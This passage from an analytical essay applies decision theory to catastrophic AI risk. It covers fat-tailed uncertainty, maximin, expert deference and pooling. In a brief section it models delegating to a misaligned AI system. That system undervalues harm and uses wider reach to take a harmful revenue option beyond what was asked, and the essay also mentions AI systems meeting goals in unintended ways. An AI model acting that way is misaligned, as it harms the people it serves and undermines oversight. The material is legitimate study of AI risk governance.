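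*f*(*y*) ∝ [1 + (*y* − *μ*)² ÷ (*n* × sample variance)]^(−(*n* + *k*)/2)

This curve looks almost normal near the middle, but its tail is much fatter. With ten degrees of freedom, for example, the chance of a result six standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 15,000, compared with 1 in a billion on the normal curve.

The average of e^(−*γy*) is the integral of e^(−*γy*)*f*(*y*) over all values of *y*. As *y* falls towards minus infinity, e^(−*γy*) grows exponentially while *f*(*y*) shrinks only as a power of *y*, so their product grows without limit and the average is infinite. If *γ* is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite too. No finite amount of data removes the problem, because extreme events are rare and few of them appear in any sample.

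Weitzman kept the result finite by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending, by analogy with the value economists place on reducing an individual's risk of death. With *γ* = 2, a value of 100 times annual consumption implies a floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a value of 1,000 times implies about 0.1 percent. The theorem is that, for any given *n* and *k*, the amount people would give up today rises without limit as this value does. A modeller can always make the answer finite by choosing a floor, but the answer may then depend heavily on that floor, and nobody knows how to set it.

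The result holds only if consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, the harm from each further fall grows without limit, and the prior leaves enough probability on very large values of *s*. Critics have mostly attacked the first two conditions, which concern how bad the worst outcome can be, rather than the third, which concerns how little people know.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, who created the DICE climate model, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that no loss is infinitely bad. He imagined an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, they should pay even if the chance of the asteroid hitting and wiping out all consumption were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is very expensive, so he suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but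 not infinitely bad. In the extended example, if no loss can exceed 4,000, the list stops there and the moderate policy is best.

He also looked for evidence of bounds. He argued from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide could not plausibly cause more than about 12°C of warming. He then examined output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. The distribution of these declines had a fat tail, but expected marginal utility would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. The output data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because a collapsing country can still get food and aid from other countries.

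Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that the theorem does not model any policies. A government should compare how much harm each policy prevents, so an appalling outcome that no policy can prevent is irrelevant to the choice.

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He said he was less attached to the mathematics than to the idea behind it, and pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's advice to cut emissions gradually also depends on how he happened to model extreme damage.

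Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from assumptions few people would accept once they saw the implications. Weitzman's point about bounds still holds, because any bound needs a justification and the best policy may depend on which bound is used. Physics may limit how far the climate can warm, but it does not limit the loss from human extinction, which depends on how much people value future generations. In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that there is no universal rule for when to rely on cost-benefit analysis.

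### Aversion to ambiguity

People in Weitzman's model are unsure about *s*, but they combine everything they know into one distribution. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people do not think this way. In a version of his example, event A has a probability of one third, and events B and C share the other two thirds in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on A than on B, yet would rather bet on "B or C" than on "A or C", choosing the bet with known odds each time. The first choice implies that A is more likely than B, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

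The best-known model of such choices dates from 1989. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the decision-maker a set of priors instead of one. She calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in the set and judges the option by the lowest figure. In terms of losses, she chooses the policy *a* that achieves

min over *a* of max over *p* in the set of [Σ *p*(*s*) × loss(*a*, *s*)]

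Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person chooses in this way exactly when her preferences meet certain conditions. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, because a mixture can hedge against not knowing the odds.

Suppose that the government's advisers put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent. Every policy's expected loss is highest at 20 percent, where it is 84.8 for doing nothing, 47.4 for the moderate policy and 38.5 for the strong one. The government therefore adopts the strong policy. It would do so for any set of probabilities whose highest value is above 14.3 percent, so a single adviser with an estimate above that level could determine the policy, even if the others had little trust in her.

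A stricter approach is to prefer one policy to another only if it is at least as good under every prior. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts this with judging each policy by its worst prior. The stricter approach doesn't rank any of the three policies here above another, because each is best at some probability between 0.1 and 20 percent.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the decision-maker say how credible she finds each prior. If *μ*(*p*) is the weight she gives to prior *p*, she chooses the policy with the lowest value of

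Σ over *p* of *μ*(*p*) × *ψ*(expected loss under *p*)

This is their formula rewritten for losses. If the function *ψ* is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected loss. If *ψ* curves upwards, high expected losses count more than proportionally, and the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

For instance, suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. If the government gives the second expert a weight of 24.6 percent, its average probability is still 5 percent. It adopts the moderate policy if *ψ* is a straight line or squares each expected loss, but it adopts the strong policy if *ψ* raises each expected loss to the fourth power. As the curvature of *ψ* increases without limit, the model approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

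As Klibanoff and colleagues emphasise, the smooth model separates how much the experts disagree from how much the government minds not knowing who is right, whereas a set of priors combines the two. Research can reduce the disagreement, but voters may reasonably ask why their government should mind at all. If it pays extra whenever the odds are unclear, it will have less to spend on well-understood dangers, where the same money might save more lives.

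### Rules that use no probabilities

If people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, they face Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. One response is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given state of the world is its loss minus the lowest loss that any policy would have achieved in that state.

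| Policy | Worst loss | Regret if mild | Regret if serious | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 400 | 0 | 5 | 330 | 330 |
| Moderate | 205 | 4.5 | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| Strong | **70** | 29.1 | 17 | 0 | **29.1** |

Both rules lead to the strong policy, while the expected-loss rule leads to the moderate one. But the two rules are not equally cautious. We can measure the difference by raising the cost of the strong policy from 30 and finding the cost at which a government following each rule would give it up.

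| Rule | Highest cost at which the government adopts the strong policy |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, with catastrophe at 5 percent | 15.3 |
| Worst prior, with catastrophe at 0.1 to 20 percent | 38.9 |
| Minimax regret | 83 |
| Maximin | 165 |

A government that follows maximin would pay more than ten times as much as one that minimises expected loss. One that follows minimax regret would pay an amount in between, because it also considers what it would waste if the problem turned out to be mild.

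If every state is treated as equally likely when nothing is known about the odds, the choice of policy can depend on how the modeller divides the states. In the example, this rule also leads to the strong policy, but it leads to the moderate policy if the modeller divides the mild state into five equally mild ones, even though the danger is the same. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) rejects the rule as essentially arbitrary.

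### The case for regulating AI by maximin

Some legal scholars want to apply maximin to AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies to the essay that called AI risk estimates too unreliable to inform policy. He argues that regulators have long acted on dangers they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change, and that waiting for exact numbers could delay action until it is too late. He thinks that if a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulators should choose the policy with the best worst case. He called California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of advanced AI, a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

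Tokson also argues that experts' estimates have some basis. An estimate of extinction risk can combine the chances that people build extremely capable AI, that it is misaligned, and that it then destroys humanity. Each of these events has partial precedents. For example, AI systems have already met their stated goals in ways their designers did not want, and invasive species have wiped out native ones.

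These two parts of his case are in tension. He says that in one survey most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. If a government can rely on such a figure, it can calculate expected losses, and in the example a 10 percent chance of catastrophe still leads to the moderate policy. Otherwise, it needs another reason to believe the risk is more than trivial. A defender of maximin could answer that people often know a risk is not negligible without knowing whether it is 2 percent or 20.

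The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a more careful defence, which Sunstein discusses. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcome of the alternatives unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Suppose one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to take the second.

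### Objections and Sunstein's conditions

When all of Gardiner's conditions hold, Sunstein observes, the advice is close to trivial, since anyone would give up a little to remove a possible catastrophe. Real precautions seldom cost as little as $50. For AI, the condition most likely to fail is that people care little about gains, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing large benefits to health, safety and income, perhaps including some we would now call miracles.

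Precaution can also create new dangers, so people can imagine worst cases with or without it. Suppose someone points out that the strong policy might delay a medicine needed to stop a deadly pandemic, for a total loss of 450. A government that follows maximin would then switch from the strong policy, whose worst loss was previously 70, to the moderate one. If the pandemic scenario has a one-in-a-million chance, it adds less than 0.001 to the strong policy's expected loss. But maximin ignores probabilities, so the choice depends on which policy has the worse imagined outcome.

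Because maximin ignores likelihood, it also raises the expected loss when catastrophe is very improbable. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were one in a million, the expected loss would be 6.0 for doing nothing and 30.6 for the strong policy, yet maximin would still lead to the strong policy. Economists have often complained that the rule makes sense only for infinitely risk-averse people. Sunstein thinks this complaint is mistaken under pure Knightian uncertainty, because it assumes probabilities that nobody has. He accepts that it has force when people know that the probability lies within a low range.

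Some economists reply that the probabilities always exist, since people's choices reveal how likely they think the outcomes are. Sunstein answers that his two dogs' choices also reveal judgments about strangers and strange noises, and that this does not make those judgments a sound basis for policy. That is a fair reply to the claim that uncertainty does not exist, but it does not show that a government would do better by ignoring its rough judgments altogether.

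He also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually put some limits on a probability, and those limits may be enough to decide. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, however likely each value in that range is. The same reasoning applies between the two thresholds in the misalignment example.

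For the cases that remain, Sunstein thinks that maximin makes most sense when

- the worst case under one policy is much worse than under the other;
- the policies do not differ hugely in what they could gain;
- following maximin does not itself cause extremely large losses.

A government can often judge whether maximin is reasonable without probabilities, if it can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. In the example, the strong policy reduces the worst loss from 205 to 70 and costs 25 more than the moderate one. Maximin seems reasonable here, unless the strong policy would delay benefits of AI that are much larger than its stated cost.

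The conditions are harder to meet when there are many dangers at once. A society that spent whatever was needed to remove one possible catastrophe after another might have nothing left for lesser but still very bad harms that were 90 percent likely. Even so, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a possible catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions. How much that matters depends partly on how often warnings of catastrophe have turned out to be false alarms.

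### Assessing AI risk without a single probability

Lohn proposes that experts rate the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. The two figures need not add up to 1, and the remainder is the share that is unknown. He calls the figure for the evidence in favour Belief. Plausibility is Belief plus the unknown share, or everything that the evidence has not ruled out. The corresponding probability is Belief divided by the sum of the figures for and against.

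| Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Both experts in the table would say "25 percent", but the first has a settled view and the second is almost entirely ignorant. Lohn also shows that a sceptic at 0.1 percent and a worried expert at 25 percent could agree exactly on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it. They could see where they disagree if they gave separate figures for the evidence on each side.

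Combining the experts' answers is harder. Suppose two experts assign 0.15 and 0.20 to the evidence for catastrophe. If they treat the remainder as unknown, the standard method gives a combined Belief of 0.32, because it treats their answers as independent evidence for the same conclusion. If they treat the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 0.042. Other methods give different answers, and Lohn acknowledges that some lead to paradoxes. He also warns that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have more practice estimating.

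A government that uses this method must still decide how much weight to give to what nobody knows, which is the question the models of ambiguity were built to answer. Suppose it consults the nearly ignorant expert in the table. It should do nothing if it acts on her Belief of 0.1 percent, but adopt the strong policy if it acts on her stated probability of 25 percent or her Plausibility of 99.7 percent.

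### Harms that nobody has listed

All these methods start from a list of possible outcomes. Even maximin requires someone to have thought of the worst case. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for advanced AI this list is badly incomplete. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to measure it. Many possible harms from AI have never happened, and nobody has thought of some of them. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

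The proposed remedy is to write detailed disaster scenarios and have insurance specialists price them. The idea comes from a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one team would write a scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would publish the results, update its overall estimate of the risk and commission another scenario. Each round would identify some harms that no one had imagined before, so that they could be included in the expected-loss calculation.

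Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague threat may look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step. Spelling out the steps could also make a threat seem more likely, since people often find a more detailed story more believable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. The underwriters would have no record of past AI catastrophes to check their prices against, and nobody could tell how much of the danger was still missing from the list.

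## Theory: when a layperson should defer to an expert

So far the government has formed its own probabilities and chosen its own policy. But a minister who cannot interpret a safety test has to rely on someone who can. She might defer by adopting the expert's probabilities or by letting the expert choose the policy. We assume for now that experts report their beliefs sincerely, because advisers who could gain by misreporting need a different model.

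### Beliefs about the expert

The minister is unsure how severe the problem is and what the expert thinks about it. Philosophers model both uncertainties with a set of possible worlds. Each world specifies a severity and the probabilities the expert holds in it. The minister has her own probabilities over the worlds, and these already express how much she trusts the expert. If she thinks the expert is more likely to be worried in worlds where a catastrophe is coming, then learning that the expert is worried should raise her probability of a catastrophe.

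The simplest rule for deferring, known as Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probabilities exactly on learning what they are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why this rule fails for "modest" experts. The best-informed person in a field may not be certain that she is the best informed. A minister who learns that she is then knows something the expert does not, and copying the expert's number would ignore it. They propose a weaker condition called total trust:

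average of *X*, given that the expert expects *X* to be at least *t*, ≥ *t*

The average uses the minister's probabilities, and the condition must hold for every quantity *X* and every number *t*. It means that if she learns that the expert expects a quantity to be at least *t*, she expects at least *t* too. The quantity could be the number of deaths or the loss under some policy. It could also be 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if not, in which case expecting at least *t* means giving catastrophe a probability of at least *t*. The same condition with "at most" in place of "at least" follows.

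Total trust limits what the minister can believe even before she hears the expert. If she is sure that the expert would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, her own probability must be at least 10 percent. If someone's estimate is lower than any she thinks a group of scientists might give, she does not trust them in this sense, even if she claims to.

### A two-state example

For simplicity, this example combines the mild and serious states into one, with an average loss of 6 if the government does nothing. The minister gives catastrophe a probability of 5 percent. She does not know the expert's probability, but she thinks it depends on the true state as follows.

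| | Not catastrophic (0.95) | Catastrophic (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability of catastrophe | 0.5% | 60% |
| Policy the expert would choose | Do nothing | Strong |
| Resulting loss | 6 | 70 |

The minister's expected loss is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 70 = 9.2 if she lets the expert choose. If she chooses for herself, she adopts the moderate policy and her expected loss is 17.85. When the problem is catastrophic, the expert is far from certain that it is, but in both states the expert's probability of catastrophe is closer to the truth than the minister's 5 percent. The minister therefore totally trusts the expert.

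If the expert's probabilities were reversed, so that she said 60 percent when there was no danger and 0.5 percent when there was, letting her choose would raise the expected loss to about 49. Total trust would fail because the minister, after learning that the expert's probability is at least 60 percent, would conclude that there is no catastrophe.

New Reflection, an earlier repair of Reflection, does not rule this expert out. It requires the minister to adopt the probabilities the expert would hold if she learned what her own probabilities were. An expert who is reliably wrong passes this test, since learning her own probabilities would reveal the true state to her. But she decides without that knowledge, so the minister should not let her choose. Dorst and colleagues use a similar example to argue that New Reflection is too weak.

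### Why trust and delegation go together

The main theorem in *Deference Done Better* is that the minister totally trusts the expert if and only if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing herself. This assumes that the minister and the expert care about the same things.

Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and let *X* be the amount by which A's loss is lower than B's. The expert chooses A when she expects *X* to be at least zero. By total trust, the minister, on learning this, would also expect *X* to be at least zero, and so would think A at least as good as B. When the expert chooses B, the "at most" version of the condition gives the same result for B. The minister therefore cannot expect to do better by choosing A or B in advance than by deferring to the expert. The proof for three or more policies is harder.

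For the other direction, suppose total trust fails for some benefit *X*. Then for some *t*, the minister would expect less than *t* from *X* even after learning that the expert expects at least *t*. Now suppose the choice is between *X* and a sure payment very slightly below *t*. The expert takes *X* whenever she expects at least *t* from it, but the minister would then prefer the payment. So the minister does better by always taking the payment than by deferring to the expert.

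Before deferring to an expert's decision, a layperson must trust her estimates of quantities as well as her probabilities for events. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a layperson trusts an expert about the probability of every event, even conditional on other events, and still should not let her choose. The expert decides whether to take a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three states holds. She will accept the bet whatever she turns out to think, but the layperson expects to lose 0.26 on it. So if a policy choice depends on how large a disaster would be, trusting an expert about whether it will happen is not enough.

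Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure. Expecting them to be more accurate by a single measure, such as average squared error, is not enough for total trust.

Few real experts deserve trust on every question. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same research, describes a rain forecaster, Alice, whose probability of rain is always 0, 25, 75 or 100 percent. You think there is a 40 percent chance of rain. If you learned that Alice's probability was exactly 75 percent, yours would be 70 percent, because you consider her a little overconfident. If you learned only that it was at least 75 percent, yours would be 75 percent. You should let her decide any bet on rain rather than decide yourself before hearing her forecast. For example, suppose a bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 73 percent.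 She would accept it if her probability was 75 or 100 percent, and across those cases you would expect rain 75 percent of the time.

You would do better still to hear her forecast and decide for yourself, since you would decline that bet when she said 75 percent. Likewise, a minister with some knowledge of her own may gain more from an expert's numbers than from the expert's decision, if she can interpret the numbers.

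### Experts who want something different

The theorem assumes that the expert and the minister agree on how bad each outcome would be. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has to decide whether to delegate to a better-informed AI system while unsure of both the system's beliefs and its values.

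They prove that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever the person would strictly prefer one action to another after learning what the system believes and values, the system must prefer it too.

A single disagreement violates the condition. Suppose that the person would prefer action *a*, given what the system believes and values, but the system would choose *b*. We can construct a decision between two options that lead to *a* and *b* respectively if the system has those beliefs and values, and to the same result otherwise. If she delegates this decision, she gets *b* when she would prefer *a*, and gains nothing in the other cases. She should therefore not accept universal delegation, which would include this decision. The proof assumes that such combined options are always available, that the system knows its own beliefs and values, and that it might settle a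 tie either way.

A government rarely has to delegate every conceivable decision, and for a particular one it can tolerate much more misalignment. Suppose that an AI system knows exactly how severe a danger is, but gives harm only 40 percent of the weight that the government gives it. With the policies and losses of the running example, it would do nothing about a mild or serious problem and adopt the strong policy against a catastrophic one. The government would have chosen the moderate policy against a serious problem, so the system sometimes chooses badly. Its choices still lead to an expected loss of

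0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 70 = 9.20

which is well below the 17.85 that the government expects when it chooses for itself. In fact, delegating is better as long as the system gives harm more than 2.5 percent of its proper weight, because until then it does at least something about a catastrophe. But if the government already knew that the problem was serious, the same system would cost it 20 instead of 15.

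A layperson can do worse by deferring to a better-informed expert whose values differ from hers. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Before deciding for her, Bob can rule out one value that the box does not contain, but his own payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. Alice would get 2 on average by always opening the box and about 1.92 by leaving the choice to Bob.

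The third factor in the model is reach, the options and problems available to the agent. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can encounter only three kinds of box, while Bob can encounter those three and two more, both good. Her average payoff is 0.67 if she chooses for herself and 1.9 if she delegates to Bob. Alice should compare how well she would do on the problems she would face with how well Bob would do on the problems he would face.

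Reach can also make delegation worse. Suppose the AI system above finds another option, unavailable to the government, that brings in 10 units of revenue and causes 20 units of harm. The system counts this harm as only 8, so it takes the option along with whichever policy it has chosen. The government's expected loss rises from 9.2 to 19.2, and it would have done better choosing for itself. So a system that was safe to rely on when it could only pick from a list may not be safe once it can devise policies, even if its values have not changed.

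The model includes no method for measuring an AI system's values or reach. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but they accept that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. They also assume that the system maximises expected utility, which real AI systems may not do consistently.

### Dividing the work between experts and the public

A government can avoid much of the problem of differing values if experts supply the probabilities and the public, through its representatives, supplies the losses. This works only if the experts can report what they know without relying on their own values.

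In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) raised a classic objection to the view that scientists can do their work without making value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Before the first atomic explosion, the Manhattan Project's scientists had to accept the hypothesis that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wondered how high a probability they had required. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

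The running example has the same difficulty, because an expert cannot say whether the danger is "high enough for strong action" without choosing a value for the catastrophic loss. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. If the loss is 400, the strong policy is best only when that chance is above 14.3 percent, so she should say no. If the loss is 1,200, the strong policy is best above about 4.7 percent, so she should say yes.

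Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. He pointed out that people may use a hypothesis for many purposes, and that how bad an error would be depends on the purpose. A given probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and scientists can't tell from the hypothesis which use people have in mind. On this view, the expert in the example should report 8 percent and leave the decision to the government.

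Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, so the same problem arises. This argument seems too quick, because a person can be 80 percent confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. But a published probability usually comes from a long analysis that involves choices.

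In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argues that the value judgments lie in those choices. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, which sets how large the difference between exposed and unexposed animals must be before they attribute it to the chemical. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. Researchers also have to classify unclear data and interpret their results. They make all these choices before the findings reach the public, so policymakers cannot weigh the risks of error for themselves.

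Douglas thinks that values matter only for deciding which errors to risk, and that they cannot serve as evidence. A scientist's dislike of a chemical, for example, is not a reason to believe that it is harmful.

Gregor Betz has defended a broader version of Jeffrey's reply. He argues that scientists who cannot justify a precise probability can still avoid value judgments if they state their uncertainty openly and hedge their claims until little doubt about them remains. They might give a range, or say only that an outcome is possible. He cites the practice of the UN's climate panel. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes this and argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists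 who advise governments. Hatchwell offers a new defence of Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

How well hedging works depends on the decision. If an expert can honestly say that the chance of catastrophe is between 2 and 10 percent, the government knows that the moderate policy is best, and she has not had to judge how much weight to give a catastrophe. If she can honestly say only that the chance is between 0.1 and 20 percent, any of the three policies could be best. She will then face pressure to be more definite, and her values may affect what she says. The division of labour is still worth attempting, because an expert who reports probabilities and explains which errors her methods tend to make gives the government more information than one who reports only a verdict.

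### How can a novice tell who is an expert?

Total trust describes the beliefs that would justify deference, but the minister also needs grounds for those beliefs. She does not know enough to judge the expert's work directly, and if she did, she would have less need of an expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/expert problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

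- the arguments that rival experts give, including how well they answer one another;
- agreement from other experts;
- other people's assessments of the experts, including their qualifications;
- signs of interests or biases;
- the experts' past records.

Each kind of evidence about expertise has limits. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and another avoids them, but a quick and polished debater can be wrong. Qualifications help only if the institutions that award them can recognise expertise. Goldman thought experts' track records might be the best evidence, because a novice can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

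Track records are hardest to use for the dangers discussed here. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the minister has to judge experts on easier questions and hope that their skill carries over. Forecasting studies have measured experts' accuracy on questions with known answers, and these questions tend to be about nearer, more ordinary events.

The minister does not need to be sure that someone is an expert, however, and the confidence she needs depends on what the adviser says. Suppose that a genuine expert would correctly report the result of the safety test from the first section. An impostor would raise alarms at random, and just as often overall, 14 percent of the time. Let *h* be the minister's probability that her adviser is genuine. After each report, her probability of catastrophe is

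- alarm: *h* × 32.1% + (1 − *h*) × 5%
- no alarm: *h* × 0.6% + (1 − *h*) × 5%

The strong policy is best above 14.3 percent, so she should act on an alarm if *h* is more than about 0.34. Doing nothing is best below about 1.0 percent, so she should act on a reassuring report only if *h* is more than about 0.90. She can therefore reasonably act on a warning from someone she thinks is probably an impostor, but not on reassurance from someone she thinks is probably an expert. This asymmetry depends on the prior, the costs and the losses in the example. If the strong policy were much more expensive, she would need a higher *h* to act on an alarm.

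### When experts disagree

Suppose the minister considers the two experts from the earlier example equally credible. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, which implies doing nothing, and the other puts it at 20 percent, which implies the strong policy.

The most common way to combine such figures is linear pooling, which takes their weighted average. Equal weights give 10.05 percent, which makes the moderate policy best. Neither expert would have recommended that policy, but it is sensible for someone who thinks either of them could be right. The exact weights matter little, since the moderate policy is best whenever the worried expert's weight is between about 5 and 72 percent.

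Under geometric pooling, the minister instead multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With only two states, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' odds against catastrophe are 999 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the square root of 999 × 4 is about 63, so the pooled probability is 1 ÷ 64, or about 1.6 percent. The moderate policy is again best, but by a small margin.

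The two methods differ most when one expert gives a very small probability. If the sceptic lowered her estimate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, the linear result would hardly change, but the geometric one would fall to about 0.5 percent, and the government would do nothing. If she said zero, the geometric result would be zero whatever the other expert's estimate. Linear pooling gives more influence to the worried expert. If he raised his estimate from 20 to 30 percent, the linear result would pass 15 percent and the government would choose the strong policy, while the geometric result would be about 2 percent.

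Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the minister pools the experts' probabilities before or after updating them by Bayes's rule. If a safety test sounds an alarm, she gets 12.5 percent either way, whereas linear pooling gives 50 percent if she pools first and 35 percent if she updates first. Linear pooling has a different advantage: it gives the same chance of catastrophe however finely she divides the other states. With geometric pooling, dividing them more finely can change that chance if the experts also disagree about how likely a mild problem is compared with a serious one.

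Neither method is always right, because the best way to combine the figures depends on why they differ. Suppose that both experts started from the government's prior of 5 percent and then saw different evidence, with independent errors. The minister should then combine the evidence instead of averaging the conclusions:

pooled odds = prior odds × (first expert's odds ÷ prior odds) × (second expert's odds ÷ prior odds)

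| Method | Chance of catastrophe | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 10.05% | Moderate |
| Geometric pooling | 1.6% | Moderate |
| Combining independent evidence | 0.5% | Do nothing |

The last figure is low because the sceptic's evidence must have been very strong to move her from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, while the other expert's evidence was much weaker. Combining evidence can also give a result outside the range of the experts' estimates. If both had independently moved from 5 to 20 percent, their combined evidence would justify an estimate of 54 percent, whereas either kind of average would be 20 percent.

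This method is wrong if the experts disagree for some other reason. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior and update by Bayes's rule cannot disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Experts who still disagree after long discussion probably have different priors, or at least one of them is reasoning badly. A weighted average is then easier to defend, with each expert weighted by how likely they are to be right.

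### Why ten experts may count for little more than one

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose two experts, each as reliable as the safety test, both raise an alarm. The first alarm raises the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 32 percent. If the experts' errors are independent, the second alarm raises it to 81 percent. If the second expert always repeats the first, the chance stays at 32 percent. If she copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges for herself, it rises to only 45 percent.

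Goldman made the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. However many followers agree with him, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed even if he were wrong. A follower's support is useful evidence only if she would have been less likely to support a false claim.

Experts can also share errors without copying, because they studied the same textbooks or use the same data. If *n* experts estimate a quantity with equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

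*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, ten experts are worth about 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 4.8. No number of them is worth more than 5. Once a panel has a few dozen members, the government would learn more from one expert with a different method than from many more with the same training.

Outsiders have trouble seeing when experts' views depend on one another, because people often give arguments for a view that they actually took from someone else. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that this has happened among people who work on the risks of AI. It contends that many of them expected human-level AI within a decade mainly because people they respected did, so the consensus looked broader than it was. A copied belief can still be true, and the essay does not measure how much copying took place. It recommends that people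 say openly when they are deferring and to whom. Critics could then examine the original argument, and a government could avoid counting it several times.

How a government consults experts also affects how strong a piece of evidence their agreement is. Sharing answers between rounds, as in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, can correct mistakes, but it also makes agreement in the last round weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been in the first.

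## Theory: advice from experts with interests or reputations of their own

In the models so far, every expert reports sincerely. Real advisers may own shares in the companies they assess, depend on grants for studying a danger, or hope to be remembered for predicting it. A layperson who suspects any of this has to consider what the adviser would have said if the facts had been different.

### How much distrust makes an alarm useless

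In the running example, the expert reports either alarm or calm. If the public trusts her, an alarm raises the public's expected severity from 25.7 to 85.7, above the 62.5 at which the strong policy becomes best.

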